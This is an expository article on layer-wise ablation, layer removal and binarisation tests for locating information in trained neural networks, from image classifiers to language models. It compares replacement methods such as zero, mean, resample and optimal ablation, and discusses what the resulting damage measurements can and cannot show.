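# Layer-wise ablation and binarisation tests for locating information in trained neural networks

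## What these tests are meant to show

Layer-wise ablation and binarisation tests change only one layer of a trained neural network and measure how much worse the network then does on a task. Ablation removes or replaces a part of the network, while binarisation reduces each weight in the layer to a single bit. Engineers use these tests to find layers they can shrink or delete. Researchers also use them to find where a network stores its knowledge, but that use is much harder to justify.

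### Layers, weights and bits

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, into an output through a series of stages. A stage with its own adjustable numbers, called weights, is a layer. The numbers a layer passes on are its activations, which change with every input. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The weights stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the design behind current large language models, "layer" here means one block of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, together with the feed-forward computation that treats each position separately.

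Many networks also have residual connections. A residual connection is a path that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. With $x_\ell$ for what enters layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for what the layer computes,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

In a network with skip connections, the input $x_\ell$ still reaches the next layer if a tester deletes $f_\ell$. Without a skip connection, $x_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(x_\ell)$, so setting $f_\ell$ to zero stops all information about the input at that point. Deleting a layer therefore does much more damage in the second design, regardless of what the layer had learnt.

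Networks commonly store each weight as a 32-bit number. *Binary Neural Networks*, a survey by Qin, Gong and colleagues (2020), gives the example of VGG-16, an image classifier whose weights, about 140 million of them, take up more than 500 megabytes at that precision. At one bit per weight, they would take up less than 20 megabytes. Quantisation means rounding weights or activations to fewer bits. Binarisation is the extreme case, in which each weight keeps only its sign and shares a common magnitude with others.

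### The damage formula

Let $S$ be a score for which higher is better, and let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$ be the weights of the network's $L$ layers. The tester puts some other weights $\tilde\theta_\ell$ into layer $\ell$ and touches nothing else. The damage is the intact score minus the score after the change:

$$D(\ell) = S(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_\ell, \dots, \theta_L) - S(\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_\ell, \dots, \theta_L).$$

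If the measure is a loss or an error rate, the two terms swap places because lower is better, so a positive $D$ always means worse performance. The same subtraction applies when a tester overwrites the layer's output instead of its weights.

The idea goes back at least to the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They also explained why large weights don't guarantee relevance. A unit's strong outgoing connections may cancel each other out or feed units that are already close to their limit. The unit's activity may also vary so little that a constant could replace it.

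In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, where its error rate was 34.74%. They then reset one block at a time to the random weights it had before training. The error rate averaged 38.54%, so the mean damage was 3.8 percentage points. The standard deviation across blocks was 5.36 points, larger than the mean, so the average describes few of the blocks well. When they trained the same design on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images, the mean damage was about 1.4 points. The value of $D$ depends on the intervention, the task and the score as well as the layer, so it means little when reported without them.

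The formula also assumes that the network gets no further training after the change. Some testers do retrain, and they need to say so, because retraining can remove most of the effect. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues picked the two layers of VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16, whose ablation did the most harm. They removed a quarter of the filters (sets of weights that each respond to one pattern) in one of these layers and retrained the network. After a single pass through the training data, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the original, although in one of the two layers the initial drops had differed by up to 30 points between runs. Damage after retraining measures how easily the surviving weights can take over, which is worth knowing but is different from how much the trained network relied on the layer.

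### From damage to location

People infer from $D$ that a layer contains what the task requires, because the network could do the task before the layer was changed and no longer can.

Qin and colleagues say that researchers can use binarisation to check a layer's importance, by switching the layer between full precision and one bit. If performance falls greatly, they write, "we can conclude that this layer is on the critical path of the network". They also note that designers of binary networks usually keep the first and last layers at higher precision, and they take this to mean that those two layers matter more to the network's predictions.

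This is the claim to examine, and it has gaps. Qin and colleagues do not say how large a fall counts as great, or compare it with the fall after some other disturbance of equal size. "Binarising a layer" is also ambiguous, because it can mean rounding only the weights or rounding the activations too. In their figures for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one-bit weights throughout the network lowered accuracy by about 7 points with the ABC-Net method, and adding one-bit activations lowered it by about 20 more. Those networks were trained with the binarisation in place, so the figures do not measure $D$ as defined above. The habit with the first and last layers is evidence that rounding hurts there, but it does not show why. The position of these layers at the two ends of the network may be part of the reason.

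Researchers make the same inference about language models, often with "knowledge" in place of "importance". In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reasoned from the opposite result. If deleting a layer leaves question-answering scores unchanged, they argued, its weights are not needed to store the knowledge that the questions require. With a little further training to repair the join, they could delete roughly half the layers of Llama-2-70B, mainly deep ones, before its scores collapsed. They concluded that the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge.

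The tests show almost directly that the network can answer these questions without the deleted layers, but this result does not extend to every task. Deleting any layers lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of how well a model picks the continuation of a passage. The claim that the knowledge sits in the shallow layers is a hypothesis about why the network can still answer the questions. Gromov and colleagues mention a rival hypothesis, that current training methods fail to make proper use of the deeper layers.

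Other work builds on such results. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that deleting shallow layers from Llama2 7B and Mistral 7B reduced performance the most on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and it chooses the first half of the network as the place to inject new knowledge. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) reports from a causal intervention that factual knowledge in Mamba-2, a language model that is not a transformer, localises to layers 32 to 36. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, describes the uneven sensitivity of layers to binarisation as "non-uniform importance". That change in wording does little harm when the goal is to allocate bits, which only requires knowing which layers are sensitive to losing them, but editing a fact or certifying that a model has lost one requires knowing considerably more.

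### The precedent of brain lesions

The reasoning behind these tests comes from brain research, where scientists have removed tissue to learn its function for over two hundred years, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018). Meyes and colleagues proposed applying this method to artificial networks by damaging a region in a controlled way, seeing which abilities suffer, and inferring what the region does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on interpreting networks, carefully states the assumption behind lesion studies as being that a deficit shows the region is involved in producing the behaviour. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the region stores the information the behaviour relies on.

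In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a network to turn strings of letters into representations of word meanings, then damaged it and compared its errors with those of people who have deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. Damage to almost any part of the network produced the disorder's characteristic pattern of errors, so the pattern did not show where the damage was.

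Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesions on a system whose workings engineers know completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor chip of an early games console and disabled each transistor in turn while the chip tried to start one of three video games. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that one of these transistors is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong, because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game requires and another does not. The game did need the transistor, but that did not show that the transistor contained anything specific to the game.

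### Three senses of "in this layer"

Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "the information is in this layer", which has at least three meanings.

Saying that a layer contains information may mean that an observer can read the information from the layer's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a property of the input, such as which digit an image shows, from the activations alone. A probe's success does not show that the network uses that information. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) gives a clear example. The researchers reduced the language model Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight and translated its intermediate activations directly into word predictions. On questions the reduced model got wrong, a signal for the correct answer still emerged in the middle and later layers, though it was weaker than in the original model.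 At 2 bits, the signal never formed. Both reduced models get such questions wrong, so the score alone would not distinguish the two failures.

It may mean that the network needs the layer for the task, which is the sense that $D$ addresses most directly. For single units too, being able to read information from a unit doesn't necessarily mean that the network needs it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews experiments in which how selectively a unit responded to one class of image had little relationship to how much accuracy the network lost without that unit.

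Saying that a layer holds information may also mean that its weights hold what the network learnt from data. Training would then have added something that the random starting weights lacked, and the network's performance would depend on it. Most people seem to mean this by stored knowledge. Formal measures exist for how much information weights carry about the training data, but the plain idea is enough here. Showing that a network needs a layer does not show that the layer's weights hold anything learnt.

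A small network shows how the three differ. Zhang and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 256 units each and a final layer that picks one of ten digits. An observer can read the digit from the third hidden layer's activations, since the final layer is a linear classifier that uses only those activations. The network also depends on the third hidden layer, because accuracy fell to the level of guessing when Zhang and colleagues replaced its weights with new random ones. But when they restored the random weights the layer had before training, the network still worked, so the task did not depend on what training had changed in that layer. Resetting the first hidden layer to its starting weights, however, severely harmed performance.

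The original random weights probably work where fresh ones fail because the other layers adjusted throughout training to the particular way the third hidden layer scrambled the signal, and fresh weights scramble it differently. The layer is therefore critical when tested with fresh random weights but dispensable when tested with its original ones. Both results are valid, but the tests measure different things. Only the test with the original weights helps show where learning took place, and it does so for one layer at a time, with the others in their trained state.

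The reverse case, where information is readable and learnt but the network does not need it, appears in a still smaller network by Mozer and Smolensky, with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A always agreed with the correct output, while input B had a correlation of only 0.6 with it. Training still gave B a substantial weight, 1.23 against 3.15 for A. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, but removing B raised it by almost nothing. A damage test therefore misses the information that B carried and the network had learnt, because A alone determines the correct output in every case. The example removes inputs rather than layers, but the arithmetic does not depend on that difference.

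### The order of decisions

A tester must first choose whether to investigate what information can be read from a layer, whether the network needs that layer, or what the layer learned in training, because each question requires a different test. Finding out what can be read requires a probe, and ablation cannot replace it. To test whether the network needs the layer, the tester can delete it, replace its output with a neutral one, or round its weights. A tester who rounds the weights must also decide whether to reduce the precision of the activations. Testing what the layer learned requires a saved copy of the weights from before training.

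Next, the tester chooses the task, the score and the control runs, such as adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error. Ideally, the tester fixes all of these before seeing any results. The tester then measures $D$ for each layer and checks how much of the pattern the layers' positions would produce anyway, and whether other layers have compensated for the missing one. Finally, the tester writes the conclusion, which should name the intervention, the task and the sense of "in" that the test could address.

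## Removing or skipping a layer

The most direct way to change a layer is to take it out and run the rest of the network as usual. In a network with residual connections, the tester sets $f_\ell$ to zero, which replaces

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell) \qquad \text{with} \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell .$$

Researchers variously call this removing, deleting, skipping or zero-ablating a layer. They call it pruning when the aim is a smaller model.

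The tester scores the intact network on a fixed set of examples, zeroes layer 1, scores the network on the same examples, restores layer 1 and repeats this for each remaining layer, without retraining. A network with 32 layers needs 33 scoring runs. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) did this for two families of language models on a single graphics processor, and each full pass over a model's layers took 4 to 11 hours. They zeroed every weight matrix and bias in the layer. Zeroing only the last matrix and bias of the attention and feed-forward parts would have had the same effect, because everything each part computes goes through that last step.

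### Skipping half of a transformer layer

A transformer layer adds to its input twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward computation:

$$\hat{x}_\ell = x_\ell + a_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = \hat{x}_\ell + m_\ell(\hat{x}_\ell).$$

The tester can set $a_\ell$, $m_\ell$ or both to zero, and the choice can matter a lot. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, tried all three on the last layer of Llama2-7B and measured perplexity on 100 samples of text from books. Perplexity rose from 7.60 for the intact model to 13.37 without the whole layer and 12.35 without the feed-forward part, but only to 7.65 without attention. Someone who only removed the whole layer would not know that most of the damage came from losing the feed-forward part.

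Nepal and colleagues found a similar split in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the feed-forward part lowered mathematics scores about as much as removing the whole layer. In layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B, attention and the feed-forward part both contributed. The drops from removing each part separately need not add up to the drop from removing the whole layer, because removing attention also changes the feed-forward part's output by changing its input from $\hat{x}_\ell$ to $x_\ell$.

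### Deleting layers from image classifiers

A network without residual connections computes something like $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, so zeroing the output of $f_2$ stops information about $x$ from reaching $f_3$. The tester can instead connect $f_1$ directly to $f_3$ if the output of $f_1$ has the dimensions that $f_3$ accepts. But the result mostly shows whether $f_3$ can work with a kind of input it never had in training, rather than how much $f_2$ contributed.

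Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared networks with and without residual connections on CIFAR-10. Their network without residual connections was a 15-layer VGG, with 128 channels in every layer so that they could remove any layer. Deleting any one layer reduced it to chance, which is 90% error on CIFAR-10's ten classes. Their residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and an intact error of 6.10%. Deleting one block made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that shrink the image, in which case error rose modestly. They saw much the same pattern in a 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet.

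Veit and colleagues then deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. Deleting ten blocks raised the error to around 20%, more than three times the error of the intact network, though they describe this as a slight drop in performance. Deleting 20 blocks reduced performance severely.

They explain this tolerance by treating a residual network as a collection of many paths. At each block, a signal can go through the block or around it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block closes half of them, whereas a VGG network has only one path and loses it. Long paths suffer most. If someone deletes $d$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that survives is

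$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}.$$

With 54 blocks and one deletion, 91% of the five-block paths survive, but only half of the 27-block paths.

Training also seems to depend mainly on the short paths. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, and found that almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that it used mainly short paths. Its error was 5.96%, about the same as the full network's.

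The path picture is only approximate. The blocks are nonlinear, so $f_3(y + f_2(y))$ does not split into one term for $y$ and another for $f_2(y)$, and deleting $f_2$ changes what $f_3$ computes on the remaining paths. Still, the experiment shows that we should expect little damage from deleting a single block of this kind of residual network. Little damage is therefore weak evidence that the block had learnt nothing.

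### Removing a fraction of a layer

When only some of a layer's units are removed, the rest still pass signals to the next layer, even in a network without residual connections. In each of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers, Meyes and colleagues (2019) zeroed the incoming weights and biases of 10% or 25% of the filters, choosing filters with similar weights. They formed a group starting from each filter in turn and averaged the drops in accuracy.

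At 10% removal, layers 33 and 46 stood out (the numbering counts other operations, not just convolutional layers). At 25% they stood out less, because removing parts of layers such as 7, 17 and 20 now did much more harm, while layer 40 was hardly more sensitive than at 10%. A ranking of layers can therefore depend on how much of each layer the tester removes. The same percentage also removes more filters from a wide layer than from a narrow one.

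The ranking also varied with the class of image. When Meyes and colleagues removed 10% of the filters from layer 7 or layer 20, one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes lost far more accuracy than average, but it lost less than average when they removed filters from layer 33. Accuracy on some classes improved after a removal. Meyes and colleagues concluded that the network represents the features of a class in a somewhat localised way. This is plausible, but their validation set had only 50 images per class, so a single image changed a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and some of the variation between classes may be chance.

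Researchers also remove parts of layers from language models. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a model with a group of units in every layer designed to compute logical operations. Zeroing that group in the first layer raised perplexity by about 187, compared with 1 to 6 for any single deeper layer. Zeroing it in all layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so the logical operations cannot account for all of the damage.

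### The claim that deep layers are dispensable

In 2024, two groups reported that removing many layers from language models did little harm, and that the removable layers were mostly deep ones.

Gromov and colleagues reasoned that deleting a layer should do little harm if its output is nearly the same as its input. They therefore measured the angle between the activations entering one layer and those entering the layer $n$ steps later, and removed the block of $n$ layers with the smallest angle. These blocks were mostly in the deeper part of the network but did not include the final layer. Gromov and colleagues also expected deleting deeper layers to do less harm because fewer layers follow them to propagate the change.

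They scored the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions with four options each. After a short period of retraining, accuracy stayed roughly flat until they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. It then fell sharply to the level of guessing. Without retraining, accuracy also stayed roughly flat at first, but the drop came slightly earlier.

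Men and colleagues ranked layers by a similar measure, one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, and removed those with the lowest values, without retraining the model. The table gives their results on MMLU and on XSum, a test of writing short summaries of news articles.

| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU, before → after | XSum, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
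| Llama2-7B | 27.1% | 45.39 → 43.96 | 19.40 → 0.67 |
| Llama2-13B | 24.6% | 55.00 → 54.69 | 23.45 → 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 53.87 → 45.77 | 20.82 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 59.50 → 52.11 | 25.02 → 15.14 |

*ShortGPT* removed 10 of the 40 layers in Llama2-13B. Its introduction gives the model's MMLU score after removal as 52.2 instead of 54.69, but the drop is small either way. After layer removal, Llama2-7B kept 86% of its average score across 13 benchmarks but could hardly write a summary.

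Both groups selected layers that changed the activations very little. Their results show that most such layers are deep, and that a model can do without many of them when it only has to choose between given answers. They do not show that every deep layer is dispensable, or that a model can do without them when it has to generate text.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at what happens inside the model after a skip. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics set, skipped one layer at a time without retraining, and recorded how much the contribution of every later layer changed:

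$$\frac{\lVert (x_{\ell+1} - x_\ell) - (\bar{x}_{\ell+1} - \bar{x}_\ell) \rVert}{\lVert x_{\ell+1} - x_\ell \rVert},$$

where the bars mark activations after the skip. They kept the largest value over all positions and problems. They also measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved.

Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. In a variant of the test, they skipped the layer only for the earlier part of the text and measured the effect only on the later part. There, layers in the second half made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top. (*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same procedure to models of protein sequences.)

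When Csordás and colleagues included the word the model was currently predicting, they found that the late layers mattered about as much for the output as the early ones. They concluded that late layers do important but largely independent work, refining the current prediction instead of producing results for later use. Their results therefore don't support deleting the second half of the layers, though the abstract could suggest otherwise because it says that skipping these layers has a much smaller effect on "future computations and output predictions".

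That distinction matters a lot when a model writes its own text. Csordás and colleagues ran fixed text through the model, so a worse prediction at one word could not alter the words that followed. When a model writes out a solution, a wrong digit becomes part of the input for every later step. So skipping a layer can have almost no effect on future words in their test and still ruin an answer that the model writes itself.

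Nepal and colleagues zeroed each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn, again without retraining, and measured accuracy on written solutions. For most layers the loss on mathematics was limited, but removing layer 23 of Qwen's 28, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama's 32, cut accuracy by 60–80%. Removing the same layers also caused unusually large drops in versions of the models that had received different kinds of further training. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10–30%.

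The damaged Qwen model still wrote fluently. When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute, it set up the right division but got 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Nepal and colleagues concluded that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. A simpler possible explanation is that a mathematics problem needs several correct steps in a row. If removing a layer cut the chance of getting each step right to 80%, a five-step solution would succeed about a third of the time, while a one-step factual answer would succeed 80% of the time.

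Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing a single layer can harm arithmetic even when there is no chain of steps in which errors could compound. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only whether the correct digit was its most likely next output. Removing single layers near the middle still caused substantial drops in accuracy. Compounding errors therefore cannot be the only cause, although the result does not establish that those layers are specialised for arithmetic.

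Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and tested them on mathematics, programming and summarisation. The layers whose removal caused sharp drops differed between models, and some of Qwen's early layers could be removed with little harm. XSum scores mostly held up, whereas they collapsed when Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of a 7B model. Removing many layers together may still do harm even if removing each one alone does not, and Shrestha and colleagues state that they do not treat the effects as additive.

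*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that 21 of 31 testable layers in LLaMA-2-7B could each be removed with a perplexity increase of less than 0.5. Removing layer 12, which is far from the end, raised perplexity the least. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) skipped layers in a model that handles images and text, and found that reasoning depended mainly on the late layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and generation. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues showed this year that the layers of Llama and Qwen models that look redundant can change substantially with the objective used to identify them.

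In these tests, many individual layers, often in the middle or later part of a model, are dispensable for particular tasks. The results contradict the general claim that deep layers are dispensable.

### Inputs that later layers never met in training

Even when removing a layer causes large damage, some of that damage may have little to do with what the layer computes. The later layers were trained on activations that included its contribution, and without it they receive activations that differ in size and direction from any they received in training.

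In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the effect of removing a layer depends partly on how large its output is relative to that total. Csordás and colleagues confirmed that in Llama 3.1 70B the total grows rapidly with depth, faster than the layers' outputs. If a layer's output has size 5, removing the layer takes away a third of what the next layer would have received when the total so far is 10, but less than a twentieth when the total is 100. These figures assume that the output points in the same direction as the total, which is rarely quite true.

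Removing a layer can change both the size and the direction of the activations passed to later layers. Current transformers rescale the activations before each attention or feed-forward computation, which corrects the size of the input but not its direction. The next layer's output is still added to a total that is usually smaller than it was in training, so that output has too much influence on the result. In networks that do not rescale, the next layer applies its weights to activations of the wrong size.

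An experiment by Gromov and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. They removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, always keeping the final one, without checking whether the activations on either side of the gap were similar. MMLU accuracy fell quickly towards the level of guessing as they removed more layers. They then retrained the shortened models on ordinary web text, and accuracy returned to about the level they had reached by choosing the layers carefully. The retraining used at most 328 million tokens (words or pieces of words), less than 0.02% of the more than 2 trillion in Llama 2's original training. Before retraining, the shortened models probably still had their knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine, but the final layer could not use the activations it was getting. So little general text is unlikely to have taught them that knowledge again.

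A tester who relied on the first score alone would therefore have greatly overestimated how much knowledge was lost with the deep layers. Testers can reduce the mismatch without retraining by replacing the layer's output with its average output, or with its output for another input, instead of with zero.

### What retraining changes

Retraining the network after removing a layer can repair the mismatch, but the score then measures how replaceable the layer was rather than how much the original network relied on it.

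Meyes and colleagues tested an extreme case of this on the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19. They repeatedly removed a random quarter of the filters in one of these layers and retrained the network, until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. Accuracy still recovered to within 4 percentage points of the original. These layers would look mostly unnecessary if judged only by the final accuracy, although they are among the most important in the network.

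Language models recover less fully on harder tasks. Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from three models and retrained all the remaining weights on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama's score on the GSM8K test fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after the removal, and retraining raised it to 51.5% at best. Qwen's fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral started at 46.1% and reached 11.3% after retraining.

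The scores before retraining suggest that the removed layers were essential to almost everything the models could do on these problems. The scores afterwards suggest that Llama and Qwen could still make up for much of the loss, and Mistral for little of it. Some of the recovery may be new learning about school mathematics instead of repair, because the training problems came from the same source as the test.

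A failure to recover is not conclusive either, since more data or a better method might have succeeded. Shrestha and colleagues tested a model with far more retraining, a public version of Llama-3.1-8B called Minitron. Its makers had removed half the layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it some more, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score, and it remained poor at simple sums. But Minitron's makers reported stronger results after additional training stages that the public version lacks, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

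Anyone who retrains a network after removing a layer should therefore report its score before and after retraining, along with the amount and type of training data. They should also give the intact network the same extra training. Otherwise they cannot tell how much of the recovery comes from adapting to the missing layer and how much from training that would have improved any version of the network.

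## Replacing a layer with a neutral output or untrained weights

Testers can replace a layer's output with a more typical value than zero, such as its average, to keep the input to later layers closer to what they received in training. They can also keep the layer running but give it untrained weights. The choice affects both which layers appear critical and how much performance drops.

### Four ways to overwrite an output

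Write $h(x)$ for the layer's output when the network receives input $x$. The tester runs the network on $x$, overwrites $h(x)$ with another value $a$, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The main choices for $a$ are:

- **Zero ablation:** $a = 0$.
- **Mean ablation:** $a = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[h(x')]$, the layer's average output over a dataset.
- **Resample ablation:** $a = h(x')$, the layer's output for another input $x'$, drawn at random from the dataset.
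- **Optimal ablation:** $a = a^*$, the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the dataset.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation and compared it with the other replacement methods. None of the replacement values depends on $x$, so the later layers get no information about $x$ from the ablated layer. Some researchers add random noise to $h(x)$ instead, which can leave part of the original signal in place.

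A transformer layer produces a separate output for each position in the text. A tester who replaces a layer's output with its mean should therefore say whether they used one mean for all positions or a separate mean for each.

### How a replacement can mislead

Suppose the input $x$ is $-1$ or $+1$, equally often, and the correct answer is its sign. One layer outputs $h = 10$ whatever the input, a residual connection carries $x$ around it, and the next layer computes

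$$\text{sign}(x + h - 10).$$

The intact network computes the sign of $x$ and is always right. With $h = 0$, it computes the sign of $x - 10$, which is negative for both inputs, so accuracy drops to chance (50%). The layer's mean output is 10, so mean ablation changes nothing.

Zero ablation makes this layer look critical, even though it carries no information about the input. This is useful to an engineer who wants to delete the layer, because the network needs the 10 and the engineer would have to add it somewhere else. But the result would mislead someone looking for the part of the network that distinguishes the two inputs.

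Mean ablation can also mislead. Suppose the layer outputs 10 for half the inputs and $-10$ for the other half, independently of the sign of $x$, and the next layer computes $\text{sign}(x + |h| - 10)$. The mean is 0, which the layer never outputs, and mean ablation reduces accuracy to chance. Resampling does not reduce accuracy, because it always supplies 10 or $-10$.

Resampling gives a misleading result when the layer duplicates information that the network already has. Suppose $x$ is 1 or $-1$, the layer outputs $h = 3x$, and the next layer computes $\text{sign}(x + h)$. If the tester sets $h$ to zero, its mean, the network still gets the right answer from $x$ alone. Resampling instead sets $h$ to 3 or $-3$ at random. Either value outweighs $x$, so the network gives the wrong answer half the time.

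| Layer's output | Next layer computes | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 10 | $\text{sign}(x + h - 10)$ | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 or $-10$, unrelated to $x$ | $\text{sign}(x + \lvert h \rvert - 10)$ | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $3x$ | $\text{sign}(x + h)$ | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

### Why the optimal constant never does more damage

The last column of the table is no accident. Let $g(a)$ be the network's average loss on the dataset when the layer outputs the constant $a$ for every input. By definition, $a^*$ is the value that makes $g$ smallest. Zero and the mean are both constants, so

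$$g(a^*) \le g(0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(a^*) \le g(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[h(x')]).$$

Resampling uses a different value each time, but each draw $h(x')$ is independent of $x$, so the average loss under resampling is the average of $g(h(x'))$ over the draws. Every term in that average is at least $g(a^*)$, so the average is too. Subtracting the intact network's loss from every quantity gives the same ordering for the damage.

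The guarantee holds only for the data and loss used to find $a^*$. The mean could do better than $a^*$ on new examples, and a constant that minimises loss may not maximise accuracy.

There is also no formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, which may not reach the true minimum. In a large model the constant consists of thousands of numbers, enough to fit peculiarities of a small dataset. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace how language models perform tasks, also starts from the mean and checks the constant on separate validation examples every 50 steps. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the validation loss has not improved for 150, and keeps the best constant from those checks. A tester who follows this procedure should also score the mean on the validation examples, in case none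 of the adjusted constants beats it.

Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's own predictions, so a constant that corrects the model's mistakes does not lower the loss. *MIB* uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task, so a fitted constant could in principle give the ablated model a lower loss than the intact one, making the damage negative.

### Missing information and false information

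A replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about $x$ that $h(x)$ carried to later layers. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat $x$ like a different input or may conflict with information from other layers and make later activations incoherent.

Every replacement in the list above deletes all the information in $h(x)$, so if one of them does more damage than $a^*$, the excess must come from spoofing. Some of the damage under $a^*$ may also come from spoofing, because every possible constant may give the later layers misleading input.

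Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They replaced one component at a time, either a feed-forward part or an attention head (one of the parallel units within attention). For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation, so most of the damage measured with the older methods on this task was apparently due to spoofing.

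An ablation method that overstated every component's damage by the same factor would still rank the components correctly. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement output from the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean, and only 0.590 for zero ablation, which changed the order of the components considerably.

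Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable standard here, but it does not give ground truth, because the altered sentence keeps everything except the names. The replacement output therefore still contains information about the original sentence, such as its structure. The method also requires someone to write a neutral version of every input, which is easy when the task depends on two names but may be impossible for a task as broad as summarising an article.

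The choice of replacement also matters when testers ablate many components together. Researchers had earlier identified a circuit for the names task by hand. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough to perform the task. Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating everything outside this circuit, and compared it with the damage for circuits found by an automatic search. When they used mean, resampled or counterfactual outputs as replacements, the search found smaller circuits that did 84–85% less damage than the hand-built one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage.

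Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuit probably contains the important components and that the other replacements made it look worse than it is. This is plausible, but fitting a constant for every ablated component also gives the network many new parameters, so some of the improvement may come from what is effectively a little extra training on the task.

### When the replacement changes which layers stand out

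Li and Janson also repeated a well-known test of where a language model recalls facts. The test uses prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The tester corrupts the words that name the subject, which makes the correct answer less likely, then restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers. If this recovers much of the lost probability, those layers apparently carry what the model needs to recall the fact.

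The original version corrupts the subject by adding random noise. Li and Janson used a fitted constant instead and compared the two methods on GPT-2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2-small, restoring five attention layers at a time at the last position of the prompt. With noise, the largest recovery was 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, however, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The noise results suggest that many layers contribute a little, while the results with the constant point to a few late layers.

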